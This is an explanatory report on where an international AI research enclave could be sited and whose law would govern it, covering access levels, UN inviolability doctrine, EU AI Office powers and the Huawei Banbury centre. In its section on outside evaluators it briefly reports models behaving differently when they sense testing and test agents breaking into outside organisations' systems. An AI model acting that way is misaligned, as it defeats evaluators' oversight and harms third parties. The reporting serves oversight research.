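# Where to put an international AI research facility, and whose law applies there

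## The facility, the parties and the legal terms

An international AI research enclave is a guarded physical facility where researchers from several states study a company's proprietary AI model from the inside. Outsiders can ordinarily put questions to such a model and read its answers. In the enclave they could also examine its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and follow what the model computes on the way to an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, with or without the consent of the developer, the company that made and owns it. Hence the guards. (Computer engineers also use "enclave" for a protected area on a chip; here the word always means a place with a door.)

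As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built an international AI research facility. Proposals for something like it go back to at least 2022, and in 2026 a group of governments called for work towards an international institution for AI. The choice of site would largely determine which country's police could enter, and help determine which courts could try a researcher who left with a copy of a model's weights.

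### Why the research needs a guarded place

Specialists sort access to a model into three levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and fine-tuning (further training on new data). The boundaries between these levels are not quite settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the London defence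 institute RUSI, allows fine-tuning at the grey-box level and extends white-box access to training data and design documents.

Most outside evaluators today work at the black-box level, where they can only query a model and read its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also work quickly; Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators limited to queries can miss a dangerous ability because they didn't ask in the right way. Access to activations makes such misses less likely because it lets evaluators attack the model more effectively than queries alone.

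Developers restrict outside evaluators' access mainly because they fear leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation, including model theft, and describe a stalemate in which these risks lead developers to limit access and evaluators lack the information they need. Google funded the project and staff of AI companies joined its workshops, so the paper is probably a fair guide to what worries developers. Theft of the weights is the gravest loss, but other information can leak too. Charnock and colleagues point out that even grey-box access can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Searching people as they leave the facility cannot detect this kind of knowledge.

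*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out a very strict tier of protection, suggests that some of this requires a building. The standard confines every system with direct access to the weights to isolated zones, each in a single physical facility and on a network with no outside connection. It counts mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, among the work that needs such access. Code must be tested and signed before it runs in a zone, and any transfer out above a bandwidth limit must be on encrypted physical media. Under rules like these, either researchers who want to work directly on the weights must travel to the model, or the developer must place a copy in another equally secure building.

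Charnock and colleagues, however, argue that a developer can offer some white-box tools through a remote interface without handing over the weights. They add that privacy-preserving technology could expand what such interfaces allow, but must first become more efficient and less cumbersome. If that works, many routine tests will not need an enclave. Enclaves seem most needed for exploratory research, where scientists cannot list in advance the operations they will want to run.

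### How the proposal developed

In a white paper, Stanford HAI (2022), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, proposed a multilateral AI research institute for international research cooperation, with an on-site laboratory at an established academic institution. In most countries, the law treats a campus like any ordinary building, so police with a warrant can search it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raises the problem of company secrets. One of its four model institutions, the AI Safety Project, would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models for safety research, much as CERN does for particle physics in Europe. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and that it "could struggle to secure adequate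 model access". Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which gives the second warning some weight.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to build advanced AI. It would study its own models, so it would not need access to those of private developers. They wanted one of the most secure facilities on Earth in a neutral location, and offered Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, its stability and its good relations with both the United States and China. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements and face imprisonment for breaking them. Choosing a neutral location would not be enough to make that threat enforceable, because only a state with jurisdiction over a scientist could imprison them.

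Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses a "CERN for AI" that is closer to the enclave. This body would leave model-building to industry but might broker access to the models for researchers. Chatham House notes that CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation with privileges and immunities, and thinks this status protects it from political pressure better than any national laboratory is protected. It also reports that developers are likely to object because proper evaluation may require the ability to copy a model. It adds that interpretability research may not need the latest models. If so, the stakes would be considerably lower, because an enclave with only older models would be a less tempting target, though its researchers would miss dangers that appear only in the newest ones.

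*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a working example is a test, described in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on protected Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The test used confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data and code hidden from the machine's operator while they are in use. The questions came from a private benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the set-up aimed to keep the model secret from the testers and the questions secret from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute then used the method with its own private prompts about harmful content. The method is a real advance for parties that don't trust each other,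 but benchmarks and prompts probe a model only through its answers. Nobody examined the model's weights in these tests, and no guarded building was involved.

On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers from twenty states and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Seven weeks later nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted on Government.nl. The developers that signed it undertake to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate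 to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. The declaration relies on existing networks of testing bodies and creates no facility. Neither the United States nor China, where most leading developers are based, signed either document.

### The parties and the three sites

Five parties have a stake in an enclave. The developer owns the model and could lose it. The developer's home state is where it is incorporated, and the developer must obey that state's orders. The host state has the enclave on its territory. Participating states belong to the international body or send researchers to the enclave. The researchers handle the model and could go to prison over a leak.

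One state can fill several of these roles. If an enclave in California held an American company's model, the United States would be both home state and host state. If the enclave were in Singapore instead, the United States would still be the home state but Singapore would be the host state, and the two governments would have different interests.

The enclave could be in one of three places. The developer could set aside rooms on its own premises, perhaps inside a data centre. A host government could provide a site, such as a national laboratory. Or the enclave could occupy the premises of an international organisation. States create such organisations, usually by treaty, and each has its own legal personality, which lets it own property and make contracts in its own name. Its premises are still on some state's territory, and a headquarters agreement, which is a treaty between the organisation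 and its host state, sets the status of the buildings and staff.

### Ownership, law, enforcement, inviolability and immunity

Five separate legal ideas affect who controls what happens in a building and whose law applies there. The building's owner does not necessarily have that control, and an international organisation's premises are not outside national law.

Ownership of a building is a property right and does not include the power to make law. A landlord who lets a shop can choose the tenant but has no say in whether selling stolen goods there is a crime. Similarly, a developer that owns the enclave's building can decide who gets a badge, but the legislature still decides what counts as theft there.

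A building is normally subject to the law of the territory it stands on. A theft inside a foreign embassy in Paris is a theft under French law, because the embassy is on French territory.

Jurisdiction to enforce a law is a state's power to act on it by arrest, search or seizure, and it mostly ends at the state's border. An English court can try a British citizen for a murder committed in Madrid, but British police cannot go there to arrest him unless Spain consents.

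Inviolability bars the host state's officials from entering premises, or from searching or seizing papers and property, without consent. For example, French law applies inside a foreign embassy in France, but French police with a valid warrant to arrest someone for theft there cannot enter until the ambassador consents.

Immunity protects a person or an organisation from a court's jurisdiction. A diplomat who injures a cyclist through careless driving has broken traffic law, but the local court cannot try him unless his government gives up the immunity, a step called waiver. Most staff of international organisations have only functional immunity, which covers acts in an official capacity and so would not cover driving home drunk.

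Inviolability and immunity are separate protections, and one can apply without the other. A researcher without immunity might be safe from arrest inside inviolable premises but not on the pavement outside.

### Why several states have a claim at once

States claim jurisdiction on several grounds. The most basic is territory, which means that a state governs what happens within its borders. Another is nationality, under which many states apply some of their criminal law to their citizens abroad. States also regulate the companies incorporated under their law, including much of what those companies do in other countries.

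Suppose a French researcher, working in an enclave in Singapore, copies the weights of an American company's model. Singapore can claim jurisdiction because the copying happened there, and France because the suspect is French. The United States can give the company orders, and may tell it to stop supplying models to the enclave. Moving the enclave to another country would replace Singapore's claim with the new host's, but would not affect France's claim or American power over the company.

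A home state can influence how its companies deal with foreign institutions, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, whose access to new models had always depended on the developers' goodwill. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration dropped the request in October. The US government had been able to make the request without entering a British building or going to a British court. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in the year the US government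 had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a restriction depends on the researcher's nationality, so it could apply even in an enclave on American soil.

### Five questions for every site

A developer that lends its model to an enclave and a state that relies on the results must each trust someone else. Answering five questions shows whom.

1. Who can enter? On an ordinary day the operator decides. The harder case is a police officer or a court official with a warrant, and there the answer depends on whether the premises are inviolable.

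2. Who can cut off access? The developer can withdraw the model, and its home state can press or order it to do so. A host state has means of its own, for instance refusing visas to researchers.

3. Who can watch the researchers? Charnock and colleagues recommend escorts and audit trails that record which files people open and what operations they perform. But whoever reads those records also learns what the researchers are testing for. A developer with that knowledge could prepare its next model to pass.

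4. Who can vouch that the model is the real one? A developer could supply an older version, or one that it had tidied up for the occasion. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often cannot verify what companies tell them about their models. Somebody whom both sides believe has to confirm that the weights in the enclave match those in the developer's own service.

5. Who can hold back findings? The signatories in Paris agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, which leaves open who decides what is sensitive. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is a scientific result and also a recipe for misuse. A developer might suppress it by contract and a government by secrecy law, and either might do so because the finding is dangerous or merely because it is embarrassing.

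## Inviolability: who may enter, search or seize

Whether police officers with a warrant can enter an enclave depends mainly on who occupies the building. On a developer's premises the warrant is enough, and officers can usually force entry if the company refuses to let them in. The company can challenge the warrant afterwards. A host government can send officials into an enclave on its own site, subject only to its own law. On an international organisation's premises, the same officials would need consent from someone who does not answer to the host government.

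The usual model for inviolability is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1946. It covers only the UN, so states that set up an AI research body outside the UN would have to write similar protections into their own treaty. The wording would matter, because the Convention treats buildings, belongings and papers differently.

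### What the 1946 Convention protects

The treaty text published by the FCDO, the British foreign ministry, covers courts, property and papers in three sections. Section 2 gives the UN and its property immunity "from every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case. A waiver does not extend to execution, the forced collection of what a court has awarded. If the UN let a company sue it and the company won, bailiffs still could not seize the UN's servers.

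Section 3 makes UN premises inviolable. It also protects the UN's property and assets, wherever they are and whoever holds them, from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of interference". The ban applies to courts and legislatures as well as to police and ministries, so a host state cannot avoid it with a court order or a statute.

Section 4 makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, along with all documents "belonging to it or held by it".

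An enclave would rely on all three kinds of protection. The protection of premises covers whatever is inside the building, including a visitor's laptop, because officials cannot enter to take it. The protection of property covers what the enclave owns, and the protection of documents covers those it either owns or possesses. A developer that lends a model to an enclave will almost certainly insist on keeping ownership of the weights, so outside the building their protection would depend on the words "held by it" in the rule on documents.

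These sections contain no exception for serious crime or national security. But elsewhere the Convention requires the UN to cooperate with national authorities so that justice can be done and nobody abuses the privileges. An organisation that refused every police request would breach this duty, but the police still could not enter without its consent.

### Local law inside the building

Section 7 of the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States on the UN's headquarters in New York puts the headquarters district under the UN's control and authority. Unless the agreement or the 1946 Convention provides otherwise, American federal, state and local law still applies there, and American courts have jurisdiction over what people do there. If an enclave operated on these terms, the host country's courts could try a researcher who copied the weights onto a hidden drive, unless she had immunity.

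Under section 8, the UN can make regulations for the district where it needs them to do its work, and American law does not apply there where it conflicts with them. If the United States objects to a regulation, the dispute goes to arbitration, and the regulation applies in the meantime. The UN has used this power sparingly. For example, a 1986 regulation limits the damages that courts can award for acts inside the district. An AI body with a similar power could make binding rules on who may inspect its machines or how long it keeps records of researchers' activity. American fire regulations continue to apply in the district, which would matter for a facility with a hall full of hot computers.

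Under Section 9, American police, military, judicial or administrative officials may not enter the district to carry out official duties without the Secretary-General's consent, and he can set conditions. Anyone who wants to serve legal papers or seize private property there also needs consent. The protection of private property is useful to a developer because it would cover a company's own servers in the organisation's building, whereas Section 3 of the Convention protects only what belongs to the UN.

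Consent can come with conditions, so the head of an enclave could let officers arrest a named researcher but forbid them to touch the computers. The head could also require the officers to have a security escort and leave their phones at the gate.

The organisation may not use the rule to shelter fugitives. Section 9 requires the UN to prevent the district from becoming a refuge for people who are avoiding arrest under American law, extradition or the service of legal papers. If the researcher with the hidden drive stayed inside, the organisation would have to let the police in or make her leave. However, the clause sets no deadline, and because it applies only to people, it would not oblige the organisation to hand over the drive.

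The host also has to keep intruders out. In 1980 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that Iran had broken its duties by failing to stop militants from occupying the American embassy in Tehran. The New York agreement requires American authorities to protect the district from outside disturbance. The people running an enclave would probably want police patrols on the street, because inviolability does not deter thieves or foreign spies.

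### Whether the rule covers model weights

Courts do not appear to have decided whether a model's weights can be part of an organisation's archives. The question matters mainly once a copy is on someone else's machine or somebody wants to use it in court, because the entry rule already protects weights kept in the building.

Two British cases are the best guide. In the more recent, *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (UK Supreme Court, 2018), the chair of a group representing exiled Chagos Islanders challenged the creation of a marine reserve around the islands. He wanted to use as evidence a cable from the American embassy in London that WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had printed. The British government objected that the archives of a diplomatic mission are inviolable, so the judges had to decide what makes a document part of an archive.

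Lord Sumption held that a document is protected if the mission's staff control access to it, regardless of its author, contents or location. He applied this test to retrievable electronic files as well as paper, and to documents from third parties. If courts applied the same test to an international organisation, it would protect a developer's files on the organisation's machines for as long as the organisation's staff decided who could open them.

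The case concerned an embassy, so this is an analogy. The 1946 Convention may protect slightly more, because it covers any document "held by" the UN, while the diplomatic treaty covers only the archives and documents "of the mission".

A host state could still argue that weights are not documents. In *Bancoult*, Lord Mance quoted two descriptions of an archive with approval. One is by Eileen Denza, who wrote a leading commentary on diplomatic law and thinks the rule should cover "all physical items storing information", which plainly includes a disk holding weights. The other, from a diplomatic handbook she co-wrote, refers to information "in words or pictures", and weights are neither.

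The host state has a better argument based on the rule's purpose. Lord Sumption explained that archives are inviolable so that a mission can do its work in confidence. A government lawyer might therefore say that the weights are commercial software on loan, and no more part of the archive than the organisation's copy of a spreadsheet program. The organisation would reply that it exists to study the model, and could add that, for Lord Sumption, confidentiality depends on a document's status, not its subject matter. The organisation probably has the stronger case, but it would be safer to add "model weights" to the definition of archives in the headquarters agreement than to leave the point to a judge.

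#### When the developer keeps the keys

The control test is a problem for enclaves because the developer will also want some control. The developer might store encrypted weights on the organisation's servers and send the decryption key from its own offices at the start of each session, so that the organisation could not open the file alone. A court could then reasonably find that the developer controlled access, and the organisation's claim that the weights belong to its archives would rest only on possession.

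The parties could reduce this risk by requiring both sides to approve every session, so that the organisation's staff also control access while the developer keeps a veto. Their contract could state that the organisation holds the copy for its official work. These arrangements might still leave room for argument.

#### On a cloud provider's machines

Protection is weaker if the organisation rents computers from a cloud provider. In principle the archive keeps its status, because the Convention applies "wherever located". Lord Sumption also accepted that a mission can send a document to another government body on terms that keep it under the mission's control. A contract that forbids the cloud provider to open or disclose the files might have the same effect. But he declined to say what terms would be enough, and a commercial provider is further removed from a mission than another part of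 the same government is.

In practice the data centre is an ordinary commercial building that police can search. A provider that receives a court order might comply before the organisation hears of it. Encryption helps if only the organisation has the keys, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights while the model runs.

The location of the data centre also matters. Lord Mance quoted Rosalyn Higgins, a leading international lawyer, who observed that an English court is unlikely to be able to enforce a document's inviolability against another country's authorities. This is a limited problem for the UN, since most states have joined the 1946 Convention and owe the UN the same duties. A new AI body might begin with only a headquarters agreement, which would bind only the host state. The words "wherever located" would then give little protection to data held in another country.

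Estonia has dealt with a similar problem by treaty. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg that the servers holding backups of Estonian state data in a Luxembourg data centre would have protection much like an embassy's. The data belong to a state, but an AI body could negotiate the same kind of agreement for rented computers.

#### After a copy leaves the organisation

The older British case concerned the International Tin Council, a London-based intergovernmental body that tried to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, its creditors went to court, and papers from its files appeared in the litigation. British law gave the Council's archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, decided in December 1987 and reported in 1988, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered what happens when outsiders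 obtain such papers by theft, secret copying, bribery or deceit.

The other side argued that inviolability restrains only the host state's own officials, so even a thief could use a stolen document in court. Lord Bridge rejected this because letting the thief, or anyone who received the document from the thief, do so would be "wholly inimical to the underlying purpose" of the rule. The Council won this point but gained little, because the decision depended on whether the people who supplied the papers had authority to do so, and the court held that they had.

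The UK Supreme Court later explained that a document loses its protection when someone with real or apparent authority passes it on. Apparent authority is the larger danger for an enclave. If a head of research sends files to a visiting scientist, who reasonably assumes that the head is entitled to send them, the scientist's copy is no longer the organisation's document. The same probably applies to a copy that the organisation sends to a participating state's research institute. The question of documents that an organisation gives to its own members arose in *Shearson Lehman Brothers*, and Lord Sumption's reading of the case suggests that the recipient's copy is outside the archive. An enclave would therefore need a short, published list of the people who can release documents.

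Publication ends the protection too. The Chagossian campaigner's cable was admissible because nobody had shown that it came from the London embassy's files and because, by then, anyone in the world could read it. Lord Sumption distinguished documents that are freely available to anyone from those that only a few people have seen. On that reasoning, weights would remain inviolable if one thief had them, but not if they were on a public file-sharing site. Lady Hale was somewhat more protective. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, she thought that control could include confidentiality markings that restrict how a recipient uses a document. After publication, a developer could still rely on copyright and other ordinary law.

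#### Evidence, and the developer's other copies

The archive rule can also hinder a prosecution. File-access logs, security video and the enclave's copy of the weights would all be the organisation's documents. A host-state court could not normally receive them without the organisation's consent, which it might be slow to give if a leak had embarrassed it.

*Rose v The King*, a Canadian spy case of the 1940s, is an awkward precedent. The prosecution relied on papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. The Quebec appeal court upheld the conviction, partly because it thought a state's right to protect itself outweighed the embassy's immunity. Lord Mance called the decision controversial but left room for "extraordinary circumstances" of that sort. A government that regarded the theft of a frontier model as a threat to national security would have an obvious reason to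 cite the case.

The organisation's inviolability does not cover copies of the weights that the developer keeps elsewhere. Lord Sumption noted that a mission's papers lose their special protection in the files of another government department, and the same reasoning applies here. The home state can send officers with a warrant to the developer's headquarters and seize the weights there. The rule therefore protects the developer chiefly against the host state. The organisation may benefit more, because its test plans, unpublished findings and notes may exist nowhere else.

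### When those in control ignore the rule

The inviolability of UN premises depends on whoever controls the territory keeping a promise, because the UN has no force of its own that could hold a building against a government. Those in control have recently broken that promise in Yemen and East Jerusalem.

The Houthi movement controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, although most states do not recognise it as the government. In August 2024 it took over the UN human rights office there and seized documents, furniture and vehicles. In October 2025 its forces entered another UN compound in the city and held twenty staff inside. A UN official told the Associated Press that the forces took phones, computers and servers. They left within days, but at the end of the year the Houthis were still detaining dozens of UN employees arrested elsewhere. Yemen is a party to the 1946 Convention, but this did not restrain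 the Houthis, who had never accepted it.

The East Jerusalem case is more instructive for an enclave, because Israel has a functioning government and courts. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed laws that banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from operating in territory Israel regards as its own. That territory includes East Jerusalem, which Israel has annexed but most states consider occupied. UNRWA's staff left their headquarters compound there in January 2025.

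On 19 December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN and others in the occupied Palestinian territory. The court answered on 22 October 2025 in *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025). Ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the inviolability of all UN premises, including UNRWA's, as UN News reported in *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). Israel's foreign ministry said that it "categorically rejects" the opinion. The court also identified an obligation to address concerns about privileges and immunities within the legal framework, so a state that suspects an organisation's staff of wrongdoing should raise the matter with the organisation through the procedures in the treaties.

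*The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025), a summary of the court's conclusions on UNRWA, points out that the court identified Israel's obligations but not the legal consequences of its conduct. The opinion therefore did not work out what Israel would owe for a breach. Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026) finds the court's reasoning largely well-founded but says it leaves some issues ambiguous, and examines in particular how the court dealt with the inviolability of UN premises.

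Less than seven weeks after the opinion, on 8 December 2025, Israeli police and city officials entered the empty headquarters compound. They took furniture and computer equipment and raised an Israeli flag. The city said it was collecting unpaid property tax. Later that month parliament passed another law allowing the government to take over UNRWA property in East Jerusalem, and in January 2026 Israeli crews demolished buildings in the compound.

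The next site Israel seized was in use. On 25 August 2026 Israeli authorities, including security forces, entered UNRWA's Kalandia Training Centre, which had taught trades to Palestinian refugees for more than seventy years. About twenty staff were there and were able to leave, according to Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026). i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu said the reason was UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism and in the attack of 7 October 2023. A senior UNRWA official called the centre the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency's last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026).

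UNRWA accuses Jerusalem's city government of seizing the agency's facilities in the Shuafat district, where the city plans to open schools. The city denies having taken them over, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*.

### What remedies followed, and how fast

On the day of the Kalandia seizure, the UN Secretary-General condemned it, citing the 1946 Convention, and demanded that Israel return all the affected premises without delay. Within three days the European Union and fourteen states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, had called the entry unlawful, according to The Brussels Times's *Diplomatic coalition condemns alleged breach of UN protections in East Jerusalem* (2026). Neither statement gave the UN a way to remove the security forces from the building.

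If the UN and a member state disagree about what the Convention requires, section 30 lets the UN ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Unlike an ordinary advisory opinion, this one must be accepted as decisive by both sides. The UN used this procedure in a dispute with Malaysia in 1998, and the court took almost nine months to give its opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary-General warned Israel that he might take the dispute over UNRWA back to the court. He could not sue Israel there, because only states can be parties to contested cases.

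Israel's courts offered another route, which was also slow. The High Court was due to hear a challenge to the original laws in August 2026, almost two years after parliament passed them. *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that ten Palestinian residents and two human rights groups brought the case. UNRWA was not among the petitioners. An international organisation has good reason to avoid a host's courts even as a claimant, since it maintains that they have no power over it.

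National courts may be unable to enforce inviolability even when they want to. In many countries, judges apply a treaty only so far as parliament has made it part of domestic law. Inviolability had legal effect in both British cases because legislation provided for it. If a host state's parliament repeals such legislation, sending in the police would still break the treaty, but the state's own judges may have no legal basis for stopping them.

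Inviolability still has value. Breaches make the news, but routine compliance by the police in Geneva or Vienna does not. Both recent cases also grew out of war, and in East Jerusalem the host wanted the organisation gone. A state that had competed to host an AI research body would usually lose more from a raid than it gained, because developers would withdraw their models and participating states would recall their researchers.

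That calculation could change if the host government came to believe a model in the enclave was decisive for its security. The remedies would then be close to useless, because they are designed for things a state can give back. Israel could still return the training centre, but returning disks would achieve nothing if officials had already copied a model's weights, which might take only hours.

A developer would therefore want protection that works before legal help is available. It could keep the decryption keys outside the host state and use machines that erase their working keys when someone opens the case, so officials who broke in would get only encrypted disks. The organisation might accept this arrangement for the weights, but it would have less reason to accept it for its own records, because whoever held those keys abroad could lock it out of its own research.

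## A facility on the developer's premises

The simplest enclave would be a set of rooms in a building the developer already runs. The weights would stay on the developer's machines, and the researchers would travel there.

Before her first visit, a researcher would sign a confidentiality agreement. A guard at the door would check her badge and take her phone. She would write the code for her experiment at one of the developer's terminals, perhaps a program that records the model's activations while it answers questions about pathogens. The developer's engineers would read the code before letting it run on the machines that hold the weights, and would check the results before she took them home. The developer's servers would log every file she opened and every command she typed.

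The developer would control the doors, the tools and the logs, and the researcher would have only the rights in her contract. If the site were in the developer's home state, one government would have power over the company, the building and the visitors.

### How outside evaluators get access now

Developers already let some outsiders test their models, mostly remotely and on terms that each company negotiates separately. The public rarely sees these contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed thirty models between 2023 and 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that the time allowed for testing before release ranges from none to more than twenty working days.

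Evaluators want more access partly because models have begun to detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which a tester who can only send questions cannot do. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages speculating that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

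Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect test awareness either. Anthropic had access to the internal activations of its Mythos Preview model, so it could look for awareness that the model didn't express. It found signs of this at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

Apollo asks for raw reasoning, activations, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its argument rests on experiments that black-box access does not permit. For the most sensitive work it suggests "protected and isolated evaluation environments", which are close to an enclave.

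### What the EU AI Office can demand

European regulators also used to depend on invitations from developers. When OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, The Decoder pointed out in *The EU wants to regulate AI* that the Commission still could not get such access unless a company offered it. That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models.

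The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the Commission's power to demand documents and information. Its *Article 92* page covers the stronger power to evaluate a model and to request access to it for that purpose, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Detailed rules followed in July 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights, for the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluators, where the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, after considering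 their ties to the developer. The developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

On paper, this is more than any private evaluator could negotiate, but it would not by itself create an enclave. Article 92 is for checking whether a developer complies with the Act and for investigating systemic risks in the EU, and open-ended research fits neither purpose very well. Scientists from an international body could use the power only if the Commission appointed them as its experts. Neither article mentions entering a building, so the Commission might have to accept a remote connection.

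Unreleased models are a further difficulty. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the Commission's powers may be weakest for the models researchers most want to see early.

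The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By early December, the Office did not appear to have used Article 92. Staffing may be one constraint. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found its planned staffing inadequate.

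### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The closest precedent for a company-run enclave is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which the Chinese telephone equipment manufacturer opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei opened it under an arrangement with the British government, which wanted to reduce the risks of using the company's equipment in critical national networks. Analysts at the centre studied Huawei's hardware and source code and reported the weaknesses they found.

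According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but British officials controlled much of the rest. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was supposed to decide alone which products the analysts examined. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, and all permanent employees needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, which typically took six months.

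The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the British government paid for the audit.

#### What the board could assure

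The board could vouch for the analysts' skill, and it was satisfied every year from 2014 to 2020 that Huawei's headquarters was not running the centre. It could also report specific repairs, such as Huawei's fixes in 2020 for all the vulnerabilities that the centre had found and reported.

More surprisingly, the board published critical findings about the centre's owner, Huawei. Its 2018 report was the first in which it could not give assurance that the risks had been dealt with, according to Telecoms Tech News (2019). The following year the board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, as Corbett (2019) reported in *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment*. The law firm Skadden (2019) noted that the board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. In its 2021 report, the board still found no overall improvement in the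 quality of Huawei's products. The board published these findings even though Huawei had a seat on it, which is probably the best evidence that a company-owned enclave can produce honest findings.

#### What it could not assure

Finding faults in a product does not make its future versions safe. The UK Huawei oversight board's sixth report, covering 2019, gave only limited assurance that the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment could be managed, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

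The independence audit also had a large gap. The auditors agreed with the board not to assess physical access to the centre or access to its computer systems. They checked budgets, hiring, planning and reporting, so their favourable opinion could not establish whether anyone at Huawei could read the analysts' files. Researchers in an enclave would want to know that first.

Another problem was matching the source code the analysts read to the software that telephone networks run, which is compiled from source code into a form machines can execute. The NCSC expected to be able to link the two easily. During 2020 Huawei met this standard for eight product builds, and it promised to meet it for all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from that December, ten years after the centre opened.

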